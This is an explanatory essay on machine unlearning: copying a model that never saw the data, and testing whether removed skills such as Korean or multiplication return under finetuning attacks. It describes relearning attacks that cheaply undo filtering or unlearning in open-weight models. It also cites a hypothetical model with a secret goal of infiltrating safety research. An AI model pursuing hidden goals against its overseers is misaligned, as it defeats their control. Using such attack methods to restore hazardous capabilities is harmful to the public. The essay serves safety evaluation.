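# Unlearning by imitating a model that never saw the data, and whether it survives relearning

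## What unlearning aims at and why a model that never saw the data is the standard

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove data, knowledge or a skill from a trained neural network. Researchers usually judge the result by comparing it with a network that was never trained on the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to match the outputs of such a network almost perfectly, but it still relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the other network learned it.

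The result matters to anyone who has to judge whether something has been removed from a model, because most claims of removal are based on the model's outputs.

### Training a model and comparing it with another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have perhaps 100 million weights, and the largest current models have trillions.

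Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which uses an enormous body of text. At each position in the text, the training procedure computes a loss, which measures how poor the model's prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen body of text, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

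In unlearning research, the forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. The reference model is the original trained model, which has both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities. The oracle is a model trained the same way but without the unwanted data. In one of Lee and colleagues' test cases, the wanted skill is English and the unwanted one is Korean, so the oracle is a model with the same design trained only on English.

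Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, which carries more information than the single token that happened to follow in the text. The measure of mismatch is usually the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where P is the teacher's distribution, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token x. The result comes in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

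Suppose that only three tokens are possible, that the oracle gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and that a student gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085 nats.

This is also the student's extra cross-entropy loss on text drawn from the oracle's distribution, where the oracle would average 0.802 and the student 0.887. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.092. The forward direction weights each token by the oracle's probability, so the student is penalized most for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the oracle.

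### Removing records and removing a capability

The older aim of unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often apply this right to trained models as well as databases, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still open to debate. Destroying a whole model because one person asked for deletion would be extreme, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data. The technical task is therefore to remove the influence of that person's records while keeping what the model learned from the other data.

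This aim has a precise definition. Let D be the training data, S the forget set within it, and A the training procedure. Training involves chance (the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run), so A(D∖S), training on everything except S, yields a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning is a procedure U that takes the trained model and S and produces models with precisely that distribution. Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what anyone can infer about a single record, and requires that for every set O of possible models

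Pr[U ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ O] + δ,

and that the same hold with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no test of the finished model could come out positive more than about 10.5 per cent more often, in relative terms, after unlearning than after honest retraining. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that such guarantees exist mainly for simple models. For large neural networks researchers mostly test closeness empirically, and they test it on outputs, because nobody can compare distributions over billions of weights.

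The capability aim is to remove a skill or a body of knowledge, such as how to write malware. Here the forget set is only a sample of what is to be removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the removal of listed records "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a behaviour. The standard for untraining is A(D∖S), the model retrained without the listed records, and the standard for unlearning is A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example that displays the behaviour, listed or not.

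The two standards can require opposite treatments of the same forget set. Suppose the training data contain many thousands of examples of a skill, and the forget set contains fifty typical ones. A model retrained without those fifty would be about as skilled as before, so the right response to a privacy request is to leave the model nearly unchanged, while removing the skill would take a large change. Lee and colleagues aim to remove capabilities, and their forget and retain sets are curated demonstrations that need not be subsets of the pretraining data.

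Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling this unlearning. They argue that a goal like "forget bomb-making" is a matter of policy, because someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry, and no subset of the training data determines the answer. They would use the word only for deleting a specified dataset, judged by comparison with a model retrained without it. On their account, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures suppression, because a low score is not evidence that a model resembles a retrained one.

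Triantafillou and colleagues partly concede this objection, noting that very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, arise from so many kinds of example that S_full may have no natural boundary. The objection is strong for hazardous knowledge, where the oracle is only as well defined as the filter that produced its data. It is much weaker in experiments where the researchers assemble the training data themselves and can leave out the Korean documents or the multiplication problems, so these artificial domains are a good place to test the standard.

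### Why retraining is the standard, and what it costs

The retrained model is appealing for both aims because nothing has to be proved about it. Data that never entered training cannot have shaped the weights, and nobody can draw out a skill that the model never acquired. Bruce Lee, the first author of the 2025 paper, describes the absence of such a skill as the promise of unlearning for safety in the essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

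The retrained model also provides a stopping point for unlearning. Many methods raise the model's loss on the forget set, and without a target they can raise it too far, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "missing targets" problem. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to its counterfactual value, the loss that a model trained without the forget set would have. This value varies by example, and it may be low, because a retrained model can get some forget examples right by generalising from the remaining data. A model that fails or refuses every forget question may therefore be further from the standard than one that answers a few. Georgiev and colleagues' remedy, in principle, is oracle matching, which finetunes the trained model until its outputs agree with those of the retrained model, or oracle, on both the forget set and other data. In practice they predict the oracle's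 outputs statistically, since obtaining a real oracle would require retraining.

Unlearning exists as a field because retraining a large model from scratch is often prohibitively expensive. Privacy requests could arrive by the thousand, and Bogen and colleagues observe that batching them would reduce the number of retraining runs but could still leave many. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) add in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that owners of a deployed model often no longer have complete access to the original data.

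Lee and colleagues also cite the labour of labelling an entire pretraining corpus as an obstacle, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to filter text related to biological threats out of a pretraining corpus. In some runs, a small classifier then checked the documents that the list flagged. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. Filtering before the first training run therefore looks practical where vocabulary identifies a topic fairly well, but a developer who decides to filter afterwards would have to retrain the model.

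Not everyone accepts this standard. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him, because generative models generalise beyond their data. Alkhatib and colleagues go further and would drop retraining as the benchmark. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may reveal them. They want to define unlearning as a statistical bound on how often bad outputs occur.

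This seems a reasonable choice for a model that a company runs on its own servers. But a bound on outputs applies only to the certified weights, and it no longer holds once someone else finetunes them.

### Forgetting that holds under pressure

Lee and colleagues build that possibility into their definition of the problem, which they call robust unlearning. A method receives a reference model, a retain set, a forget set and additional unlabelled training data, and it returns a new model. A good method scores high on the retain evaluation, which measures the wanted capabilities, and low on the elicited forget evaluation, which measures the unwanted capability after a deliberate attempt to bring it out. They elicit the capability with a relearning attack, in which they finetune the model on the forget set at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and count only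 the strongest recovery. Suppression, which keeps a capability out of the outputs but leaves it easy to recover, can do well on an ordinary forget test and fail this one.

No method can hold the elicited score at zero forever, because any model capable of learning Korean will learn it from enough Korean text. The oracle has to acquire the skill from nothing, so unlearning counts as robust when the capability returns no faster than it does in the oracle. Exact unlearning would meet this test automatically, because if the weights have the same distribution as retrained weights, the same finetuning gives the same distribution of results. Closely matching the oracle's outputs does not guarantee robustness, as Lee and colleagues' near-perfect copy shows.

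The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred finetuning steps or fewer. Their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of finetuning on biothreat-related text.

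The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited this kind of filtering to justify releasing weights. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. Those scores compare the two versions as built and do not measure what an outsider could reach by finetuning.

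Even a true oracle offers only relative protection. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein sequence models on data without viral proteins, then finetuned them on the missing families. Full recovery cost more for larger models, but at 3 billion parameters it took only about 47 to 79 US dollars of computing time. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. Unlearning can at most aim to match the oracle, and whether that is enough depends on how hard the data and expertise are to obtain.

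Removal also matters for "inability arguments", which *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes as claims that an AI system is too weak to cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic deployment. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, devises proxy tasks that the system would have to master before it could do serious harm. The developer must then show that the system fails those tasks even after being finetuned on them, and that it will keep failing as people modify it during deployment. In an example from Lee's essay, a model with a secret goal of infiltrating safety research could do only limited damage if it robustly lacked knowledge of where researchers hold their discussions or what test environments look like. If a few steps of finetuning restore that knowledge, the inability argument fails.

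## Building the oracle and training a model to copy it

Oracle matching began as a thought experiment. In *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* (ICLR 2025), Georgiev and colleagues asked how well finetuning could unlearn if the oracle's outputs were available as targets. They assumed access to those outputs, but not to the oracle's weights, and tested whether a trained model could learn to reproduce them with little compute. Lee and colleagues later turned the idea into a test of robustness by training real oracles, which is practical for small models. How they built the models matters because a difference in relearning speed is evidence about the removed skill only if the models are otherwise alike.

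### Oracle matching as an algorithm

The procedure starts from the weights θ₀ of the fully trained model. On each pass, the algorithm takes the whole forget set and adds a random sample of the retain set. For every example x it computes the model's current logits f_x(θ), the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and measures their squared distance from the oracle's logits on the same example:

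L(θ) = ‖f_x(θ) − f_oracle(x)‖².

Gradient descent then lowers this loss. The loss is zero when the two models agree, so the algorithm has a natural stopping point on each example. Georgiev and colleagues show that SCRUB, an earlier method without such targets, reached the right value on many images and then overshot it. Oracle matching almost never overshot, and the learning rate mattered much less.

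They tested the idea on two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a larger one trained on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. Some forget sets contained between 10 and 1,000 random images. Others were coherent groups, such as dogs facing a similar direction, which are closer to what someone might want to remove in practice.

Two retraining runs never give quite the same network, so they compared distributions of models. For each forget set, they trained 100 oracles and produced 100 unlearned models. For each image, they recorded every model's margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct class. This gives two histograms of 100 margins, and the image's score is the KL divergence between them, which they call KLoM (KL divergence of margins). Zero is perfect, and the way they treat empty bins caps the score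 at about 12. They report the 95th percentile over images, so a method that does well on average but badly on a few examples cannot get a good score.

Oracle matching came close to the oracles on forgotten, retained and unseen images, using less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60 per cent of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Copying the oracle on about 4 per cent of the retain set was enough to make the model closely match it on most of the rest. The match was poorer on the retained images of Living-17, apparently because the original network had overfitted its training images. Retraining with randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting, lowered the 95th-percentile score on the retained images from 2.88 to 0.62.

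Georgiev and colleagues conclude that, for the forget sets they studied, some set of weights close to the original ones gives predictions like the oracle's. This is good news for a company handling deletion requests, because a short finetuning run can reach those weights. It is less reassuring for anyone worried about finetuning attacks, because an attacker may need to change the weights only slightly to undo the unlearning.

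Their analysis of a simpler case explains why the forget examples have to be among those the model copies. The case is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, here with 400 weights, 100 training examples and five examples to forget. Write X for the matrix of training inputs, θ* for the oracle's weights and η for the learning rate. Every step of oracle matching multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, so after t steps

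θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)^t (θ₀ − θ*).

If η is small enough, this matrix shrinks the error in every direction that the training inputs span and leaves it unchanged in directions perpendicular to all of them. If the model copies the oracle on retain examples only, X contains only those examples, and training never removes the error perpendicular to them. In the experiment, less than 0.01 per cent of the required change, measured by squared length, lay in directions that the retain inputs spanned, and copying on the retain set alone made negligible progress.

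In ridge regression, the original weights and the oracle's weights are both combinations of training inputs, so training on those inputs can remove the entire difference between them. A linear model that copies the oracle's outputs on all the training data therefore ends up with the oracle's weights. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because very different weights can produce the same outputs.

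### Predicting the oracle's outputs

Anyone who has a real oracle can simply use it, so Georgiev and colleagues turned to predictions of its outputs. The algorithm needs these for only a limited number of inputs, and researchers in the neighbouring field of data attribution already try to make such predictions. They study how a model's behaviour on a given input depends on each training example. A datamodel estimates this dependence statistically. In its linear form, it gives every training example i a coefficient β_i(x) and estimates the output on x after training on any subset S′ by summing the coefficients of the examples in S′.

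To obtain the coefficients, the researchers train many models on random halves of the training data, record each model's output on x, and run a regression of those outputs on which examples were present. The oracle's output then follows by subtraction. They take the trained model's own output and remove the contribution of the forget set S_F:

h(x) = f_x(θ₀) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in S_F.

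Suppose the trained model gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 6.0 for "dog", and the forget set consists of this photograph and two similar ones, with coefficients of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The predicted logit for a model that never saw the three is 6.0 − 2.3 = 3.7, which may still be high enough for the model to answer "dog". When Georgiev and colleagues kept only each example's effect on itself, ignoring the effects of similar examples, predictions became noticeably worse for a coherent forget set and less so for a random one.

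Datamodel matching runs the oracle-matching algorithm with h(x) in place of the real oracle's logits. In the CIFAR-10 and Living-17 experiments, this worked nearly as well as matching the real oracle and better than the earlier gradient-based methods. It also kept test accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 89 and 90 per cent, whereas plain gradient ascent, at its best setting for forgetting, reduced it to 11 per cent for one forget set.

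The comparison of computation leaves out the work of building the datamodels. The main results used 20,000 retrained models, although 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as one-time computation that a developer can spread over many deletion requests. They also tried TRAK, an approximate attribution method that needs about a thousandth of the computation. It gave worse matches but still beat the earlier methods.

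A language model would require much more computation. A classifier with ten classes needs ten predicted logits per image, while a language model needs one for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text, and Google's Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. Georgiev and colleagues therefore list language modelling among the settings that would need further techniques. Their evaluation compares only outputs, which suits a privacy request but doesn't test what happens when someone finetunes the unlearned model.

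### Two settings with a real oracle

Lee and colleagues studied that question using the real oracle instead of a predicted one. This gives the copying method the best possible targets, so if the capability still returns quickly, poor targets cannot be the cause. Both of their settings use scaled-down versions of the Gemma 2 architecture.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted capability | English | Addition and subtraction |
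| Unwanted capability | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Model | About 100 million weights, 14 layers | About 300 million weights, 14 layers |
| Reference's training | 1 billion English and 1 billion Korean tokens | 1,000 steps, about 100 million tokens; one part arithmetic to three parts English |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion English tokens | 1,000 steps, about 100 million tokens; one part addition and subtraction to seven parts English |
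| Text used for copying | English and Korean, 1:1, one pass | All four operations and English, 1:3, 1,000 steps |
| Peak learning rate, pretraining and copying | 0.0004 and 0.0004 | 0.0004 and 0.0007 |
| Evaluation | Loss on 500,000 held-out tokens in each language | Accuracy on held-out problems |

The English text comes from FineWebEdu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational quality, and the Korean text from FineWeb2, a multilingual web collection. Lee and colleagues cut documents into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens and dropped documents shorter than 50 tokens. The reference and the oracle have the same architecture and optimisation settings, so they are meant to differ only in their data.

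These are weak language models. Before any unlearning, the reference model's loss was about 4.94 nats on English and 3.47 on Korean, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7 per cent in English and 3.1 per cent in Korean. These figures do not show that the model was better at Korean, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, treats the two languages differently. The "Korean" that the experiment tries to remove is a rudimentary grasp of which tokens tend to follow which in Korean text, far short of an ability to hold a conversation. The advantage of this setting is that the capability is broad and nearly all of it comes from a known source.

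For arithmetic, Lee and colleagues generated a million training problems, half on addition and subtraction and half on multiplication and division. Some are bare equations, such as "36 / 9 = 4", and others are word problems built from templates that vary the names, objects and quantities. Operands range from 1 to 50 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 20 for multiplication and division, and every division has a whole-number answer. After pretraining, the reference answered about 87 per cent of both kinds correctly.

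The small range of operands makes the unwanted arithmetic skill narrower than its name suggests. Two numbers between 1 and 20 give only 400 ordered pairs, so hundreds of thousands of training problems must use each pair many times. Held-out multiplication problems must therefore mostly repeat products already in the reference model's training data, at most with different names and objects around them. The skill to be removed is probably closer to a large times table than to a general procedure for multiplying. Korean is a quite different sort of capability, which is a good reason to have both settings.

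Arithmetic makes up a quarter of the reference's training text, and half of that arithmetic, an eighth of the whole text, is multiplication and division. The oracle's training text replaces this eighth with English, which leaves one part addition and subtraction to seven parts English. The oracle is therefore trained on as much addition and subtraction as the reference, in a training run of the same length.

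### How the students copy the oracle

Once both models are trained, Lee and colleagues train two students to copy the oracle. The reference-started student begins from the reference's weights, as an ordinary unlearning method would. The fresh student has the same architecture but begins from random weights. Both get the same training on the same text, so the starting point is the only planned difference.

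The training text is the whole pretraining mixture, including the forget set. At each position, the oracle and the student read the same preceding text, and each gives a distribution over the next token. The loss is the forward KL divergence from the oracle's distribution P to the student's distribution Q, averaged over positions. The oracle's weights stay fixed. Georgiev and colleagues had used squared distance between logits for the same purpose, and both losses reach zero when the student agrees with the oracle.

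Both students, then, read about a billion tokens of Korean. Reading Korean here is quite different from ordinary training on Korean, because the token that actually comes next never serves as the right answer. The difference shows in the gradient. For any token v, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logit for v is

Q(v) − P(v),

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. In ordinary pretraining, P(v) would be 1 for the token that comes next in the document and 0 for all others. In oracle matching, P(v) is whatever probability the oracle gives.

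Suppose that the reference gives the next token in a Korean sentence a probability of 0.4, and that the oracle, which was never trained on Korean, gives it 0.001. For a student that starts from the reference, pretraining on this token would produce a gradient of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and push the token's logit up, while copying the oracle produces 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399 and pushes it down. A fresh student starts with a nearly even spread over the vocabulary, so it gives the token almost no probability, and copying raises the logit slightly to bring the probability towards 0.001. The first student has to suppress its Korean ability, while the fresh student has none and only has to learn how an English model responds to Korean text.

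Whether a student picks up a capability in this way depends more on the teacher's predictions than on the documents used to train the student. In an online discussion of their work, Lee and colleagues give the example of a teacher that has learned that a company has data centres in two places, y and z. A developer who wants to keep the student from learning about y might delete every sentence that mentions it and leave a harmless sentence about z. When predicting the end of that sentence, the teacher gives both places a high probability, so the student learns about y from text that never mentions it. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, filtering the text was ineffective when the teacher had still learned the unwanted information. Filtering worked better in the language setting, where a teacher's predictions on English text reveal little about Korean.

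Oracle matching reverses that arrangement by keeping the unwanted text and using a teacher that was never trained on it. The method needs that text for the reason ridge regression illustrates. If a student that starts from the reference model learned to copy the oracle only on English, training would do little to change its behaviour on Korean.

The copying run is long. In the language setting, the students make one pass over a mixture like the reference's pretraining data, with the same peak learning rate. After a brief warm-up, the rate falls gradually to a tenth of that peak. The arithmetic students train for 1,000 steps, as many as the reference did, at a higher peak rate than in pretraining. Each step covers 360 sequences of up to 256 tokens, for a total of up to about 92 million tokens. Georgiev and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, needed less than a twentieth of the computation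 of retraining. In his essay on the work, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee explains that the longer run is meant to provide enough computation for a near-perfect match. It is therefore hard to argue that the reference-started student kept its capability because the finetuning was too brief or too gentle.

In both settings the KL divergence tends to zero for both students. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two distributions is K nats, their probabilities for any set of tokens differ by at most √(K/2). That limit is about 7 percentage points for a divergence of 0.01 nats and about 0.7 percentage points for 0.0001 nats.

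A low average divergence can hide a larger mismatch on the forget set, but only up to a limit, because KL divergence is never negative. Korean makes up half of the language mixture, so the average divergence on Korean can be at most about twice the overall average. Multiplication and division make up about an eighth of the arithmetic mixture, so their average divergence can be at most about eight times the overall average. The divergence on the few tokens that carry an answer could be higher still. Anyone repeating the experiment would do well to report the divergence separately for the forget and retain sets, and to give a high percentile alongside the mean, as Georgiev and colleagues do with KLoM.

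### What could spoil the comparison

The student that started from the reference model relearns faster, and Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that training can drastically change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. That follows only if the student is faster because the reference model had learned Korean or multiplication, but several other differences between the models might contribute.

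The most visible difference is that the language oracle trained on half as many tokens as the reference. This is hard to avoid when the forget set is half of the data. Lee and colleagues matched the amount of English, which keeps the wanted skill comparable but gives the oracle a shorter training run. Replacing the Korean with a second billion tokens of English would equalize the length of training, but the oracle would then get twice as much practice at the wanted skill. A longer run could by itself make a network quicker to learn a new language, for instance by giving it better general machinery for tracking context.

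Two design choices address this worry. In the arithmetic setting, extra English fills the gap so that the reference and the oracle train for the same number of steps, and the reference-started student still relearns faster. The fresh student is an even more useful control because it reads the Korean text and trains on about twice as many tokens as the language oracle, but relearns at close to the oracle's speed. Neither the additional tokens nor exposure to Korean text as input seems to produce fast relearning.

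The fresh student does not equalise everything, however. Adding up pretraining and copying gives each model a different total:

| Model | Starting weights | Ever trained to predict the real forget text? | Total training, language | Total training, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | No | About 1 billion tokens | 1,000 steps |
| Fresh student | Random | No | About 2 billion tokens | 1,000 steps |
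| Reference-started student | Reference | Yes, during pretraining | About 4 billion tokens | 2,000 steps |

The reference-started student has had the most training in both settings, and Lee and colleagues report no control that separates the effect of this extra training from that of its earlier contact with the forget set. One could pretrain another model on English and an unrelated third language for 2 billion tokens, train it to copy the same oracle, and then finetune it on Korean. If it relearned as slowly as the fresh student, that would rule out the length of training as an explanation. Retained knowledge of Korean still seems the more likely explanation, since doubling the tokens from the oracle to the fresh student made little difference. The extra run would take little compute at this scale, so a careful test should include it.

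Another possible problem is that the oracle's training data is imperfectly filtered. The oracle never trains on the Korean collection or on the generated multiplication and division problems, but the English educational web pages in its training data surely include some that explain multiplication, and a few will contain Korean words. In slides about the work, Lee and colleagues describe the data as "perfectly filtered", which is true at the level of whole datasets, but they describe no step that removes such passages. The arithmetic oracle trains on more of this English text than the reference does, because English replaces the missing problems.

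Such leaks probably do not threaten the main finding. An oracle that has picked up a little multiplication would learn it faster during finetuning, which would narrow the gap between the oracle and the reference-started student. The measured gap would therefore be too small, if anything. But a leak does weaken a claim that some method is "as robust as the oracle", because a contaminated oracle is an easier standard to meet. When the oracle is trained on filtered web text, as it would be for hazardous biology, the strength of such a claim depends on how much of the topic the filter missed.

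Related knowledge in the retain data can also speed up relearning, even when the filter is perfect. Multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so a model that can add and read word problems already has much of what it needs to learn it. English probably helps less with Korean, though the two kinds of web page share numerals, punctuation and some names. The oracle is still correct, since by definition it keeps everything learned from the permitted data. The related knowledge also doesn't favour either student, because both nearly match the oracle's outputs on the retain set. But it does affect how far the results carry over to other capabilities. A skill that is easy to learn from retained knowledge will return fairly quickly in the oracle too, which leaves less room for an unlearned model to do worse.

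The remaining weakness is in the evidence that the student and the oracle behave alike. Lee and colleagues measure the match with the distillation loss on the kinds of text the students train on, namely web pages in two languages and arithmetic problems from fixed templates. They do not test whether the models agree on Korean written in Latin letters, requests to translate, or products of numbers above 20. The reference-started student could have learned to imitate the oracle on familiar text while still showing traces of the old skill elsewhere. This is a real possibility because *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found that models that matched a retrained one on the phrasings used in training could still reveal the forgotten facts when asked in other words.

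If such traces exist, the two models do not behave identically, and the experiment does not show that a model can relearn quickly despite a complete match in behaviour. No finite test could establish a complete match. The practical warning still holds, because an auditor who measured the divergence on ordinary samples of the forget and retain sets would have passed the reference-started student. A tester could learn more about where the match fails by holding back several phrasings, formats and ranges of numbers from the copying run and measuring the divergence on those as well. Training more than one oracle would also show how large a divergence, or a difference in relearning speed, can arise by chance. Lee and colleagues describe a single reference and a single oracle for each setting, and Yang and Yeung find that repeated retraining runs differ measurably from one another.

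## Testing whether the capability comes back under finetuning

Both students now nearly match the oracle's outputs. The remaining step is to run the relearning attack on all three models and compare how quickly each acquires the unwanted capability.

### Running the attack

Lee and colleagues attack the oracle and the final version of each student by finetuning each model for 500 steps. Every five steps, they measure performance on held-out examples of both the wanted and the unwanted capability. They repeat the attack at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. The highest is 2.5 times the peak rate of the original pretraining.

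| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning text | Korean only | Multiplication and division with English, 1:3 |
| Sequences per step | 8 | 15 |
| Maximum sequence length | 2,048 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Steps | 500 | 500 |
| Total text | About 8.2 million tokens | About 1.9 million tokens |

Finetuning on language uses about 8.2 million tokens (8 × 2,048 × 500), or about 0.8 per cent of the billion Korean tokens in the reference model's pretraining. Finetuning on arithmetic uses 1.92 million tokens (15 × 256 × 500), but only a quarter of those, about 480,000, are multiplication and division. That is roughly 4 per cent of the reference model's original exposure to those problems.

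The number of steps in a relearning attack is hard to interpret without the batch size. In the language setting, each pretraining step covered 400 sequences, fifty times as many as an attack step, so the whole attack uses only as much text as ten pretraining steps. Reports of such tests should therefore also give the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues describe their adversary as significantly stronger than those in other unlearning work of the time.

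The ten runs then become a single curve, which represents an attacker who always has the best learning rate. If a(η, t) is the model's accuracy after t steps at learning rate η, the attacker's curve is

A(t) = max a(η, t), taken over all the learning rates η.

At each step, the curve takes the highest accuracy across the learning rates, or the lowest loss where loss is the measure. Suppose three learning rates give accuracies of 20, 45 and 30 per cent after 50 steps, and 40, 60 and 70 per cent after 500. The curve passes through 45 and 70, although no single run reaches both. This slightly favours the attacker, who would need all ten runs (about 82 million tokens in the language setting) to find the best rate. The method is still reasonable because a defender cannot know which rate an attacker will use, and the search takes little compute for a small model.

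The search over learning rates should be equally thorough for every model. If a tester tries ten rates on the unlearned model and only a default rate on the oracle, the oracle will seem to learn more slowly than it can, and the unlearned model will look less robust than it is. The same bias arises if the oracle does best at the highest rate tested, since an even higher rate might do better. The tester can fix this by widening the range until each model's best rate falls between its endpoints.

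### How fast the three models relearn

In both settings, the student that started from the reference model relearns the unwanted capability much faster than the oracle learns it, while the fresh student relearns it at close to the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern on the attacker's curve and at every learning rate, so it does not depend on a particular rate suiting one model.

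They present this result as learning curves, without a summary figure for the gap. A useful one would be the number of tokens the oracle needs to reach a given score divided by the number the student needs, calculated at several scores. A ratio of 1 would mean that the student had no head start, and a ratio of 10 would mean that its past training let the attacker use a tenth as many tokens.

The oracle also learns during the attack. One author said in an online discussion that it reaches about 50 per cent in arithmetic, compared with about 87 per cent for the reference model before any unlearning. This is plausible because the skill covers only 400 ordered pairs of factors. Even if every problem took up 40 tokens, the attack text would contain about 12,000 multiplication and division problems, so the oracle can see each product many times.

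This is why the baseline is the oracle's curve and not zero. If an unlearned model reaches 55 per cent by the end of this attack and the oracle reaches 50 per cent, the unlearning has done nearly as well as any unlearning could, though it would look like a bad failure against a baseline of zero. The early part of the curve matters most, because with enough text any two models of the same design will approach the same ceiling, whatever they knew at the start.

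### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

A fast rise could have two explanations. The student may still store knowledge of Korean, such as which words tend to follow which, and finetuning may only let this knowledge affect the outputs again. Or the student may have kept only some general features that are useful for Korean, and may learn the rest from the attack text. Lee and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between these explanations because both would produce a steep curve.

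The difference matters a great deal when an attacker has only part of some dangerous body of knowledge and hopes the model will supply the rest, because useful features cannot supply a fact that is absent from the weights. If the attacker already has a good dataset, the model becomes capable sooner either way, so the difference hardly matters.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for that case. Their definition of removal concerns questions that nobody could answer by guessing from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random quantity, and let θ be the trained weights. An unlearning procedure U fully removes the information if

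I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, no method of inspecting or finetuning the unlearned weights could help anyone find the answer.

Nobody can calculate how much information about the unlearned facts remains in a large network's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and divide them at random into two groups, T and V. The developer applies the unlearning method to both groups. The attacker then finetunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since the facts in T don't help in guessing those in V, any accuracy above chance on V must come from information still in the weights. The attack can succeed because an unlearning method often hides many facts in the same way, so finetuning that exposes the facts in T also exposes those in V.

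This design answers Deeb and Roger's objection to measuring relearning time alone. Without a baseline, a tester cannot tell whether the number of steps a model needs to recover is large enough to show that the information was gone. Lee and colleagues get the baseline by training an oracle. With held-out facts, the baseline is chance, because a model that never knew the facts in V could only guess.

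Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each run had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The datasets included the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions. The developer used facts written as plain sentences for unlearning, while the attacker trained and tested on multiple-choice questions. The attacker tried six learning rates, made six passes over T and kept the best accuracy.

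Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's after the same finetuning. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. The ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 65 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent corresponds to a score of about 57 per cent, which is still 80 per cent of the way from guessing to the original, so most of the information was still there.

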